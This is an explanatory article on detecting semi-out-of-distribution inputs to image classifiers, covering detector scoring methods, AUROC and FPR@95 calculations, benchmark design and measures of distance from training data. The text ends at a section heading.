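# Semi-out-of-distribution inputs and the difficulty of benchmarking them

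## What is an out-of-distribution input, and how is a detector tested?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source of data than the examples a machine-learning model was trained on. Most research on OOD inputs concerns image classification. A classifier trained on labelled photographs of, say, ten kinds of object assigns one of those ten labels to every image it receives, because it has no output for "none of these". A detector is an additional function that flags the images that no label fits, so that a person or a fallback system can take over. Researchers usually test detectors on data unrelated to the training set. In practice, many inputs are semi-out-of-distribution (semi-OOD), which means they are close to the training data in appearance or meaning but come from a different distribution, and it is hard to build good test sets for them.

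A classifier's confidence, taken at face value, is a poor indicator of whether an input is out-of-distribution. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

### Two kinds of shift

Training data and new inputs from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID). In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) write this distribution as P(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y, and classify shifts away from it by whether the distribution of inputs or of labels changes.

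In a semantic shift the labels change, because the input depicts something new. Their example is a food classifier to which users upload selfies. No food label fits a face, so the right response is to reject the picture. In a covariate shift the inputs change but the labels stay the same. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite for detectors, gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a classifier should still label as a dog. A semantic shift always changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), as well, but P(X) can change without a semantic shift.

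Most work on OOD detection targets semantic shift and leaves covariate shift for the classifier to handle. Yang and colleagues mention medical image classification as an exception, because a cautious system might reject any input that deviates from its training data, whether or not it belongs to a known class. Whether the blurry dog counts as OOD therefore depends partly on what the system is for.

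Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and proposed one. A distribution is OOD relative to the ID distribution if, for every δ between 0 and 1 and every positive ε, some region of input–label pairs holds more than δ of its probability and less than ε of the ID probability. In other words, almost all of the new distribution lies where the ID distribution has almost no probability. For a classifier of animals, pictures of cars labeled "car" are OOD. The definition is binary and doesn't measure distance. Because it considers inputs and labels jointly, a new class is OOD even if its pictures look familiar. For a classifier of dog breeds, a wolf is as OOD as a car. The definition is too coarse for the two semi-OOD cases, near-OOD (a new class that resembles the known ones) and shifted ID (a known class whose appearance has changed).

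### From a score to a decision

A detector has two parts, a scoring function S and a threshold λ. The function assigns each input x a number, S(x), which can be read as familiarity. If S(x) is at least λ, the detector accepts x as ID; otherwise it flags x as OOD.

Choosing the threshold λ requires no OOD data. The developer runs ID inputs through the model and sets λ so that a large share of their scores, usually 95%, lies above it. The detector wrongly flags the rest as OOD. Raising λ catches more OOD inputs but also flags more ID inputs by mistake.

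Detectors differ in their choice of S. The six described here are all post hoc, meaning that they use an existing classifier without retraining it. The classifier is a neural network that first computes a long list of numbers, called features, from the image. It then uses the features to compute one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities by dividing each exp(f_i) by the sum of exp(f_j) over all classes j.

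Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a baseline called maximum softmax probability, which uses the largest of these probabilities as the score. They found that OOD inputs tend to receive lower scores than correctly classified ID inputs. A detector needs only that difference, even though the score is misleading on its own, as the 91% for noise shows.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduces ODIN, which adds two steps to the baseline. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature T, as large as 1,000 in one setting, before applying softmax. It also changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the softmax score. This can raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, widening the gap between the two.

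*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) computes a familiarity score directly from the logits f_i, without softmax. It defines the energy as E(x) = −T · log Σ exp(f_i/T) and uses −E(x) as the score. Adding the same constant to every logit raises −E(x) by that constant but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the energy score keeps information about the overall size of the logits that softmax discards. In the paper's example, an ordinary ID photograph and an image of a house number have softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, which barely distinguish them, and −E(x) values of 11.19 and 7.11.

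Two of the detectors measure distances between features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the features of each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance from the input's features to the nearest class mean. This distance gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. The full method also combines scores from several layers and changes the input's pixels, as ODIN does.

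The nearest-neighbour detector, KNN, scales each feature vector to length one, measures its distance to every training example, and uses the negative of the distance to the k-th nearest as the score. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) set k to 50 for a model with ten classes. KNN does not model the features as Gaussian clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues ran a statistical test on such features and found that they were not normally distributed.

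GradNorm computes its score from gradients, which training uses to adjust each weight in the network. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) introduced the method on the premise that gradients, like outputs and features, carry information about whether an input is familiar.

### AUROC and FPR@95 by hand

Suppose a detector gives four ID inputs the familiarity scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four OOD inputs the scores 0.75, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The OOD input at 0.75 is a problem because it scores higher than two of the ID inputs.

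AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four ID and four OOD inputs form 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The ID inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all four OOD inputs, which makes eight correct pairs. Those at 0.7 and 0.6 each score higher than every OOD input except the one at 0.75, which makes six more. The AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875.

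The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the same number comes out of the curve. Lowering the threshold step by step gives these shares:

| Accept scores of at least | ID inputs accepted | OOD inputs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.7 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.6 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
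| 0.5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The curve plots the ID share on the vertical axis against the OOD share on the horizontal axis. Its height is 0.5 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875.

FPR@95 is calculated from a single row. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only four ID inputs, accepting three would give 75%, so the detector has to accept all four to reach 95%. This lowers the threshold to 0.6, and the detector then also accepts the OOD input at 0.75. That is one of the four OOD inputs, so the FPR@95 is 25%.

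Papers differ on whether they call OOD or ID inputs "positive", and the choice affects FPR@95 but not AUROC. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones.

Neither number reflects how rare OOD inputs are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel cautioned that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. If 100 of 10,000 uploads are OOD, a detector with an FPR@95 of 25% flags 75 of them. It also flags 495 ordinary uploads (5% of 9,900), so fewer than one in seven of its flags is correct.

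### One dataset against another

To compute either number, a researcher needs inputs known to be OOD. Researchers usually treat one whole public dataset as ID and another, with no classes in common, as OOD. Each image counts as ID or OOD according to the dataset it comes from, so nobody has to judge images individually. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with this reuse of existing datasets and with the term "out-of-distribution detection". Earlier anomaly-detection work on deep classifiers had often relied on low-quality or proprietary data.

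A standard pairing is CIFAR-10 against SVHN. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains photographed digits. The researcher trains a classifier on the CIFAR-10 training images, scores the CIFAR-10 test images and the SVHN images, and computes AUROC and FPR@95 from the two sets of scores.

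The two measures can disagree about which detector is better. On this pairing, Liu and colleagues found that energy had a better FPR@95 than maximum softmax probability (35.6% against 48.5%) but a slightly worse AUROC (0.910 against 0.919). These figures also show that a detector with an AUROC of 0.919 can still accept almost half of the house numbers as familiar photographs.

The result also depends on what the developer knew beforehand. Lee and colleagues first tuned their detector and ODIN on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images of house numbers, the same kind of OOD image used in the test. With one network, AUROC was 0.899 for maximum softmax probability, 0.967 for ODIN and 0.991 for Mahalanobis distance. They then repeated the tuning without any OOD images, using ID images altered to fool the classifier. Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.955, and ODIN to 0.865, below the baseline it was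 meant to improve on. The FPR@95 of Mahalanobis distance rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. The second set of figures is more realistic, because developers cannot count on having a sample of the OOD inputs a deployed system will receive. Zhang and colleagues later required tuning images to come from classes that do not occur in the OOD test data, to avoid overoptimistic results.

By 2022 the strongest detectors scored almost perfectly on this test even without such help. Sun and colleagues applied KNN to a CIFAR-10 network with contrastive training, which draws the features of each class close together, and obtained an AUROC of 0.995 and an FPR@95 of 2.4% on SVHN. In *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark suite, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) called benchmarks with scores above 99% saturated and saw little value in improving a score from 99.2% to 99.4%.

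House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in both subject and low-level image statistics, so even a near-perfect score does not show which difference the detector picked up. A detector that responded only to the look of an image could pass, but it would flag the blurry dog and accept a new animal in an ordinary photograph. *OpenOOD* records the complaint that superficial differences between datasets were enough for a good result on early benchmarks. Some of these differences were introduced by accident when the images were prepared. Zhang and colleagues dropped two of the resized image sets that Liang and colleagues had used, because visible artefacts made detection trivial.

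Early experiments had already provided evidence that inputs closer to the training data are harder to detect. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* and tried to detect text from elsewhere. AUROC was 0.80 for tweets and 0.61 for weblogs, whose style is nearer to newswire. A year later Liang and colleagues measured the statistical distance between image datasets and found that ODIN tended to do worse as the distance shrank.

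KNN, which had nearly solved SVHN, also did much worse on harder data. Sun and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100, which contains a hundred other classes of small photographs from the same parent collection, and KNN's FPR@95 rose from 2.4% to 38.8%. Mahalanobis distance, applied to the same network, had a slightly lower FPR@95 than KNN on SVHN, at 1.5%, but a clearly higher one on CIFAR-100, at 45.5%. Someone who chose between the two detectors by their SVHN results would therefore have picked the one that did worse on CIFAR-100.

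## What counts as semi-out-of-distribution?

Researchers rarely use the phrase "semi-out-of-distribution" and mostly write "near-OOD" or "hard-OOD", usually for a new class that is difficult to tell from the training classes. *COMBOOD* (2026), which proposes a new detector, still divides its test data into near-OOD and far-OOD, two terms that don't cover shifted in-distribution (ID) data.

### Looks and meaning

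A scheme with room for both cases comes from Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They compare an input with the training data in two respects: how similar the images look (visual similarity) and how similar the things in them are (semantic similarity). For a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and cats, this gives four groups:

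| | Looks like the training images | Looks different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shows a training class | ID: a new photograph of a dog | Shifted ID: a charcoal drawing of a dog |
| Shows something else | Near-OOD: a photograph of a wolf | Far-OOD: a scanned page of text |

The charcoal drawing changes the distribution of images, P(X), but not the probability of each label given the image, P(Y | X), so "dog" is still the right answer. For the wolf and the page of text, P(Y | X) changes as well. Mukhoti and colleagues count shifted images as a kind of OOD input, whereas under the name "shifted ID" they count as in-distribution.

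The semantic axis does not capture degrees of difference. An image counts as semantically different if it belongs to none of the training classes. If those classes include dogs but not wolves or trucks, a wolf and a truck both count as different, although a wolf is much closer to a dog. The scheme therefore defines near-OOD by appearance, while in common use the term also covers closeness in meaning.

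The benchmark suite OpenOOD more simply sorts whole test datasets into near-OOD, the hard group, and far-OOD, the easy group. This avoids having to measure the similarity of individual images, but difficulty depends on the model. Mukhoti and colleagues mention a Vision Transformer (a type of image network) that had already reached an AUROC of about 0.96 with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, a standard near-OOD pairing. If "near" means "hard", this pairing stops being near once someone trains a better network, even though the images are the same. Detectors would also do worse on near-OOD data by definition. Mukhoti and colleagues object that the field has no measure of nearness independent of the model, and so no clear meaning for "near" and "far".

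### Should a detector accept shifted ID?

If a classifier labels a drawing of a dog "dog", a detector that flags the drawing rejects a correct answer. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) similarly criticized benchmarks that treat one dataset as ID and all others as OOD. Such benchmarks reward a detector for separating the dogs in CIFAR from the dogs in ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. Yang and colleagues considered this goal impractical.

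*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) made accepting shifted ID inputs part of the task. In full-spectrum detection, a detector should give high familiarity scores to ordinary and shifted ID inputs and low scores to near-OOD and far-OOD inputs.

One of their three benchmarks starts from a classifier trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The ordinary ID images are 10,000 MNIST test digits. The shifted ID images are 26,032 house numbers from SVHN and 9,298 digits from another collection, USPS, which show the same ten digits in a different style. The near-OOD images are letters from notMNIST and clothes from FashionMNIST, with backgrounds similar to those in MNIST. The far-OOD images include the photographs of CIFAR-10.

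With only MNIST digits as ID, maximum softmax probability does well. Its AUROC collapses once the shifted digits count as ID too:

| OOD test set | AUROC, ordinary ID only | AUROC, ordinary and shifted ID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| notMNIST (near) | 0.888 | 0.325 |
| FashionMNIST (near) | 0.994 | 0.397 |
| CIFAR-10 (far) | 0.987 | 0.522 |

An AUROC of 0.325 is worse than chance. It means a random letter gets a higher familiarity score than a random digit about two times in three. The FPR@95 on notMNIST rises from 43.1% to almost 100%, because a threshold low enough to accept 95% of all the digits also accepts almost every letter.

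Yang and colleagues also tested a score based on style alone, using the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer. These statistics carry information about contrast and texture but very little about what the image shows. With only ordinary digits as ID, the score reached an AUROC of 0.998 on notMNIST and 0.999 on FashionMNIST, better than every established detector they tried. A detector can therefore do well on this benchmark with almost no information about what the image shows.

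Their own detector, SEM, is meant to remove the influence of style. Its score is log p(x) − log p(xₙ), where x is the network's final features and xₙ is the style statistics, so an unusual style alone does not lower an input's score. With the shifted digits included, SEM raised the AUROC on notMNIST to 0.967. The gain was much smaller with CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as near-OOD, where SEM reached 0.747 against 0.702 for maximum softmax probability.

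Ignoring style can make detection worse, as it did in the third benchmark. The ID images there are chest X-rays from one source, and the shifted ID images are chest X-rays from two others. SEM separated them from CT scans almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.113 for maximum softmax probability. But its AUROC was only 0.525 against the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, because SEM is designed to discount style, which is an easy way to tell a photograph from an X-ray.

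The MNIST result probably comes from a harsher test than most deployed systems would face. About 78% of the digits that count as ID are shifted, so the AUROC mostly measures how the detector scores house numbers and USPS digits. Rejecting a house number is also a mistake only if the classifier would have read it correctly, because accepting a familiar class in a style the classifier cannot handle results in a wrong label.

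Some researchers don't want detectors to ignore changes in style. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues distinguish five types of distribution shift. They criticise existing research for concentrating on new classes, and argue that detectors should catch more than these because real systems meet a much wider variety of anomalous inputs.

### Elephants, corn and T-shirts

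It isn't always clear whether an image shows a training class, although the definitions so far assume it is. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives three examples of unclear cases.

Suppose "African elephant" is a training class and a test image is labeled "African bush elephant". *ImageNet-OOD* defines semantic shift as the case where the training and test labels have no member in common. Read literally, this definition makes the image OOD, because the two names differ. But an African bush elephant is an African elephant, so a classifier that answers "African elephant" is right. On the two axes of Mukhoti and colleagues, the image is ID because it looks like the training data and shows a training class.

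"Corn" and "food" overlap in a different way, because food includes corn. If corn is the training class, an image labeled "food" could show corn, which is familiar, or something new, such as a bowl of soup. Someone therefore has to look at the images, because any single decision about the whole "food" label would be wrong for some of them.

A photograph of an athlete wearing a T-shirt is harder still. Suppose "T-shirt" is a training class and "athlete" is not. The formal definition that Zhang and colleagues proposed for OpenOOD v1.5 applies to pairs of an input and a label, so the photograph is ID when paired with "T-shirt" and OOD when paired with "athlete". A detector receives only the photograph, so it has to give the same score in both cases. Full-spectrum detection doesn't help, because the style of the image is ordinary. The correct score depends on whether the user wants to know about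 the clothing or the person, which can't be determined from the pixels.

### The sorites argument

Long and colleagues concluded that the search for a border is a mistake. They compare it to the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. They give the analogy and not the individual steps, but the argument can be written out with four premises:

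1. An image from the training distribution is ID.
2. An image that differs enough from the training data is OOD. For a classifier of elephants, a picture of a gasket is OOD.
3. A very small difference never turns an ID image into an OOD one.
4. A chain of very small differences can lead from the elephant to the gasket.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 imply that the gasket is ID, which contradicts premise 2. Long and colleagues conclude that no particular amount of difference marks where OOD begins. A benchmark should therefore measure how far each input is from the training data and report how detectors perform at each distance. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, sorts images by this distance.

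The online essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* makes a related complaint about research on generalisation. It calls the division into in-distribution and out-of-distribution too broad and asks how far out of distribution an example is.

Premise 3 is the most doubtful. It is plausible if being OOD depends only on the image, but a task can draw a sharp boundary between images that hardly differ. A small visible difference between two elephant species matters to a wildlife survey that counts them separately, but not to one that counts only "elephants". Premise 4 is also less certain for real photographs than for sand, since a test collection may contain nothing halfway between an elephant and a gasket. The argument is strongest for cases like the elephant names, where neighbouring labels are close together and nobody has said which differences matter.

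A practical reply is that a deployed system has to accept or reject each input, so it can't just report how far the input is from the training data. In *COOD*, Hogeweg (2024) gives the example of software that identifies species from photographs. When a user uploads a photo of a species that the model has no class for, rejecting it is better than naming the wrong species, but the software should also reject as few photos of known species as possible.

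The two positions are compatible. A familiarity score is a matter of degree, and the threshold turns it into a decision. A benchmark could fix one threshold and report what share of inputs the detector accepts at each distance, and the developer could then choose a threshold based on how serious each kind of error is. But measuring distance does not determine which accepted inputs were errors. Long and colleagues still use a yes-or-no label in their graded benchmark, IS-OOD. They score every group in it, including the one closest to the training data, as OOD against ordinary ImageNet test images.

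### What the training task makes detectable

Distance also depends on which properties are compared. An image can be far from the training data in colour but close in shape. In a later paper, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2026 version), Long and colleagues proposed that the relevant properties are those the classifier needed to tell its training classes apart. They call the collection of these properties the Semantic Difference Space.

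The definition is simplest for a linear classifier, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose there are k classes, and the inputs of class i form a round Gaussian cloud with centre μᵢ. The Semantic Difference Space S is the span of the differences between the centres:

S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ)

It contains every direction that can be built from these differences and has at most k − 1 dimensions. The directions at right angles to S form the covariate space. The class centres do not differ in the covariate space, so its directions do not help tell the classes apart, and training drives the weights on them to zero. Long and colleagues prove that if the centre of a new class differs from that of a known class only within the covariate space, the trained classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both. No detector that relies on the outputs can then separate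 the two classes, however far apart they are.

They tested this on artificial four-dimensional data. The four training classes were centred at (2, 2, 2, 2), (2, −2, 2, 2), (−2, 2, 2, 2) and (−2, −2, 2, 2). Only the first two coordinates vary between classes, so these make up the Semantic Difference Space. They also rotated the data so that the classifier did not receive these coordinates separately. The ID test inputs came from the class at (2, 2, 2, 2). A new class at (2, 2, −2, −2) is about 5.7 units away, but it differs only in the last two coordinates, which make up the covariate space. Maximum softmax probability, energy and GradNorm had AUROCs between 0.504 and 0.505 on this class, which is about chance. A new class at (0, 2, 2, 2) is only 2 units away, but it differs in a direction that matters for the training task, and the same three detectors did better on it, with AUROCs between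 0.738 and 0.784.

For nonlinear networks, Long and colleagues derive the weaker result that the effect of covariate inputs on the output approaches zero as the training loss does. The proof requires the inputs to be independent of each other and the output to change at a constant rate within the region analysed. Real images do not meet the independence condition, since neighbouring pixels are strongly related. Long and colleagues present the result as a conceptual extension of the linear case.

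Their main test with real images uses dog breeds. ImageNet has 126 dog classes, of which they selected 100 for training. They trained one network with coarse labels, merging the 100 breeds into a single class "dog" and adding 99 classes of other things. A second network had fine labels, with each of the 100 breeds as its own class and nothing else. Both then had to detect the 26 remaining breeds. In a separate test, both had to detect 20 new classes that were not dogs. The AUROCs, averaged over three training runs, were as follows:

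| Detector | New breeds, coarse labels | New breeds, fine labels | New objects, coarse labels | New objects, fine labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.514 | 0.740 | 0.811 | 0.952 |
| ODIN | 0.526 | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.965 |
| Energy | 0.522 | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.978 |
| KNN | 0.503 | 0.754 | 0.747 | 0.980 |
| GradNorm | 0.501 | 0.589 | 0.615 | 0.943 |

The choice of labels affected scores on new breeds far more than the choice of detector. None of the 15 detectors in the full experiment scored above 0.530 with coarse labels, but with fine labels most exceeded 0.70 and the best reached 0.765.

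Labels are not the only difference between the two networks, because the coarse network also trained on 99 classes that the fine network never saw. This affects the last two columns most, since a new kind of object has little in common with a dogs-only training set but may resemble one of the 99 other classes. A further experiment avoids the problem by keeping the images of ImageNet-1K, the standard thousand-class version of ImageNet, and replacing each label with its parent category. The best AUROC fell on every OOD test set, which supports the conclusion that the labels themselves make a difference.

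The same reasoning applies to style. DomainNet is a collection of images with two labels each, one for the object and one for the domain, such as clip art or painting. Long and colleagues trained a network to recognise 300 kinds of object in five domains, then tested it on the same objects in a sixth. These images are shifted ID. They ran the experiment three times, each time leaving out a different domain:

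| Domain left out | Classifier's accuracy in that domain | AUROC, maximum softmax probability | AUROC, KNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quickdraw (rough sketches) | 14.5% | 0.804 | 0.880 |
| Infograph | 21.9% | 0.762 | 0.827 |
| Clipart | 61.7% | 0.530 | 0.737 |

In the five familiar domains, accuracy was between 69% and 74%. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that the detector treated the new domain like the old ones, as full-spectrum detection requires. Maximum softmax probability came close to 0.5 for clip art, which the classifier mostly labelled correctly. It flagged many of the sketches, but the classifier got more than 85% of those wrong. Three domains are a small sample, but they suggest that the shifted ID inputs a detector rejects are often ones the classifier gets wrong, which makes the full-spectrum failures look less like plain errors.

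The KNN results don't fit the theory well. KNN separated clip art from the familiar domains with an AUROC of 0.737, while maximum softmax probability was near chance. KNN uses the network's features instead of its outputs, so the features evidently retain some information about style even when that information has little influence on the answer.

Results on ImageNet-1K support the same conclusion. ImageNet-C contains corrupted versions of ImageNet pictures, with the classes unchanged. Ten detectors flagged these pictures about as well as they flagged pictures of new classes, with AUROCs from 0.770 to 0.862 on ImageNet-C and from 0.736 to 0.852 on NINCO, a test set of new classes. If training had removed everything irrelevant to the class, the corruption would have had little effect on the detectors' scores. Long and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet-1K may bring unintended factors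 into the Semantic Difference Space.

A low AUROC does not prove that a class is undetectable. To test how much information the features contain, Long and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD features using labelled examples of both. On SSB-hard, a set of new classes close to those of ImageNet-1K, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.968, compared with 0.772 for the best of the ten detectors. The probe trained on half of the OOD images, an advantage no deployed detector has. But its result shows that the features contained the information needed to distinguish new classes from old ones, and that the detectors used it poorly.

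Long and colleagues recommend building benchmarks from OOD images that differ from the training data mainly within the Semantic Difference Space. An unseen dog breed is a fair test for a network trained on ImageNet-1K, which has many breeds as separate classes, but not for one trained on CIFAR-10, which has only "dog". The same rule would exclude the African bush elephant if the classifier had a single class for all elephants.

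This works well as long as the training labels capture every distinction that matters to the user. A classifier that answers "dog" for an unseen breed is correct, so the detector can safely accept the picture. But a classifier that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous might be shown a new poisonous species that matches the edible ones in every feature it learned to use. The classifier would label the species edible, and the detector would accept it. A benchmark built on this rule would leave this case out as an unfair test, because the species lies outside the Semantic Difference Space.

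## Why can test sets not cover the gap evenly?

To test detectors evenly across the gap between ID and far-OOD data, a researcher must decide how many test inputs belong at each distance from the training data. This requires a distribution of OOD inputs to sample from, a measure of distance, and enough suitable images, none of which is readily available.

### No distribution to sample from

Any input outside the training distribution can count as OOD, so the set of possible OOD inputs is infinite, as Mukhoti and colleagues point out. There are also infinitely many possible photographs of dogs, but a thousand are enough to estimate how well a classifier recognises dogs, provided they come from the same distribution as the photographs it will receive later. *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) stresses this condition. OOD inputs have no agreed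 distribution, so a test set has to sample from a particular one, and a low error there is not an estimate of the error on others.

AUROC depends directly on the choice of distribution, because a "random OOD input" has no meaning until someone names the distribution Q that it comes from. Let a(x) be the share of ID inputs that score higher than the OOD input x. Then, leaving ties aside,

AUROC(Q) = average of a(x) over inputs x drawn from Q

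In the earlier example with four OOD inputs, a(x) was 0.5 for the input with the score 0.75 and 1 for the other three, so the AUROC, their plain average, was 0.875. If inputs like the one with a(x) = 0.5 were as common as all the others together, the AUROC would be 0.75 with the same detector and the same four images.

Giving every possible image the same probability under Q doesn't help, even though it seems neutral. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which makes about 10^7398 possible images. Nearly all of them look like noise, so a sample would contain no wolves. Random noise is also easy to detect, and *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel et al., 2020) reports an AUROC of 0.991 on it for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10.

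Another idea is to add a "none of these" class to the classifier and train it on examples of that class. Shafaei and colleagues objected that someone must first decide what the class contains. For a phone assistant that expects English, it could contain all other languages or all other conceivable sounds.

The most sensible distribution for a test set would be that of the inputs a system meets in use. Winkens and colleagues argue that near-OOD inputs are more common in use than far-OOD ones. For example, a diagnostic system sees patients with an unusual combination of diseases more often than it encounters a completely broken sensor. This is plausible, but they give no counts, and the mix would be different for a traffic camera. They also call the choice of an outlier dataset "a subjective design choice".

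### More than one direction

A charcoal drawing of a dog differs from photographs of dogs in appearance, while a photograph of a wolf differs from them in meaning, and there is no common unit for the two differences. Mukhoti and colleagues thought it was difficult to define a single distance between images that captures both appearance and meaning, so they measured the two separately.

Each added axis of shift multiplies the number of test sets needed. Ten steps along one axis need ten sets, and ten steps along each of two axes need a hundred. The five types of shift that Guille-Escuret and colleagues distinguish would need 100,000 sets if each type varied independently in ten steps. Real photographs don't cover every combination of steps even in a small grid, and the graded benchmark IS-OOD has empty cells.

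Shifts of the same size in different directions may also differ in how hard they are to detect. Shafaei and colleagues observed that datasets are much easier to separate by low-level image statistics than by high-level concepts.

### Four measures of distance

Researchers can use several measures to order OOD data by distance. Two compare class names and two compare images.

| Measure | What it compares | What it needs |
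| --- | --- | --- |
| WordNet path length | Positions of two class names in a hierarchy of concepts | A WordNet entry for every class |
| Word-embedding similarity | Vectors that represent two class names | A set of word vectors |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Features of a test image and of the training images | A pretrained image model |
| Confusion log probability | How often classifiers mistake OOD images for ID classes | Labelled OOD images and newly trained classifiers |

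WordNet is a database of English words that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, from "animal" down to single dog breeds. The distance between two classes is the length of the shortest path between them. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, so this distance is easy to apply there, and *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used the hierarchy to pick near-OOD classes. Classes from other datasets must first be matched to WordNet concepts. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) did this for Places365, a collection of scene photographs, before comparing its classes with ImageNet's. The paper's similarity score averages three path-based scores, the simplest of which is 1 divided by the length of the shortest path.

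Path length does not measure differences in appearance, since a drawing and a photograph of a dog are at the same place in the hierarchy. Every link also counts equally, although a link between two dog breeds may represent a much smaller difference than a link between two kinds of vehicle.

A word embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words with related meanings get similar vectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) compares labels by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between their vectors. The distance is near 0 for labels that are close in meaning and near 1 for labels that are far apart. This gives finer gradations than counting links and needs no hierarchy, but it also ignores the images. Ordinary embeddings have one vector per word, so a bird and a building machine that are both called "crane"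 get the same vector.

Nearest-neighbour distance can measure how far a single image is from the training data. It is the same calculation the KNN detector uses, applied to a pretrained network's features. This risks circularity, because a detector that relies on the features used to define "far" will do well on far data almost by construction.

The measure can register both a change of style and a new class, but it combines them in one number. It also depends on the choice of features. When Shafaei and colleagues tried nearest-neighbour detectors, raw pixels gave better results on average than features from autoencoders (networks trained to compress and reconstruct images). But raw pixels worked mainly for small, simple images, and accuracy approached chance on larger ones. Winkens and colleagues add that plain pixel distance can only identify nearly identical images.

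Their own measure, the confusion log probability (CLP), uses a classifier's mistakes. They train several classifiers on the ID and OOD datasets together, with every class of both as a possible answer. On new images from the OOD dataset, they average the classifiers' probabilities and add up those of the ID classes. The CLP is the logarithm of the average sum:

CLP = log( (1/n) Σₓ Σₖ cₖ(x) )

Here n is the number of OOD test images x, k runs over the ID classes, and cₖ(x) is the average probability that the classifiers assign to class k. A CLP close to 0 means near-OOD, and a very negative one means far-OOD. With CIFAR-10 as ID, leopards have a CLP of −1.93 and oak trees −5.34. In natural logarithms, these correspond to probabilities of about 15% and 0.5%. The difference makes sense because CIFAR-10 includes cats and dogs but no trees.

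The measure needs labelled OOD images for training, so it can describe an existing test set but cannot find the inputs that are missing from it. It also depends on what else is in the training mixture. Winkens and colleagues would ideally have trained on data representative of all possible images, but they settled for the union of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Places365 and random noise, which has 486 classes. The missing reference distribution is therefore a problem for the measure too.

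CLP is also asymmetric. Winkens and colleagues' classifiers gave CIFAR-100 images an average probability of 8.9% of belonging to CIFAR-10, but gave CIFAR-10 images an average probability of only 1.5% of belonging to CIFAR-100. Mistakes on far datasets are so rare that the ranking of those datasets depends on how accurate the classifiers' very small probabilities are, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

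The measures can disagree about the same class. The names "orange" and "apple" are close in meaning to "pear", another CIFAR-100 class, and unrelated to house numbers. But when Winkens and colleagues grouped classes by how often the classifiers confused them, oranges and apples were unlike the other CIFAR classes and ended up closer to the house numbers, which the researchers found surprising. A benchmark based on confusions would therefore place oranges much farther from other fruit than one based on names.

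### Evenly spaced on which scale?

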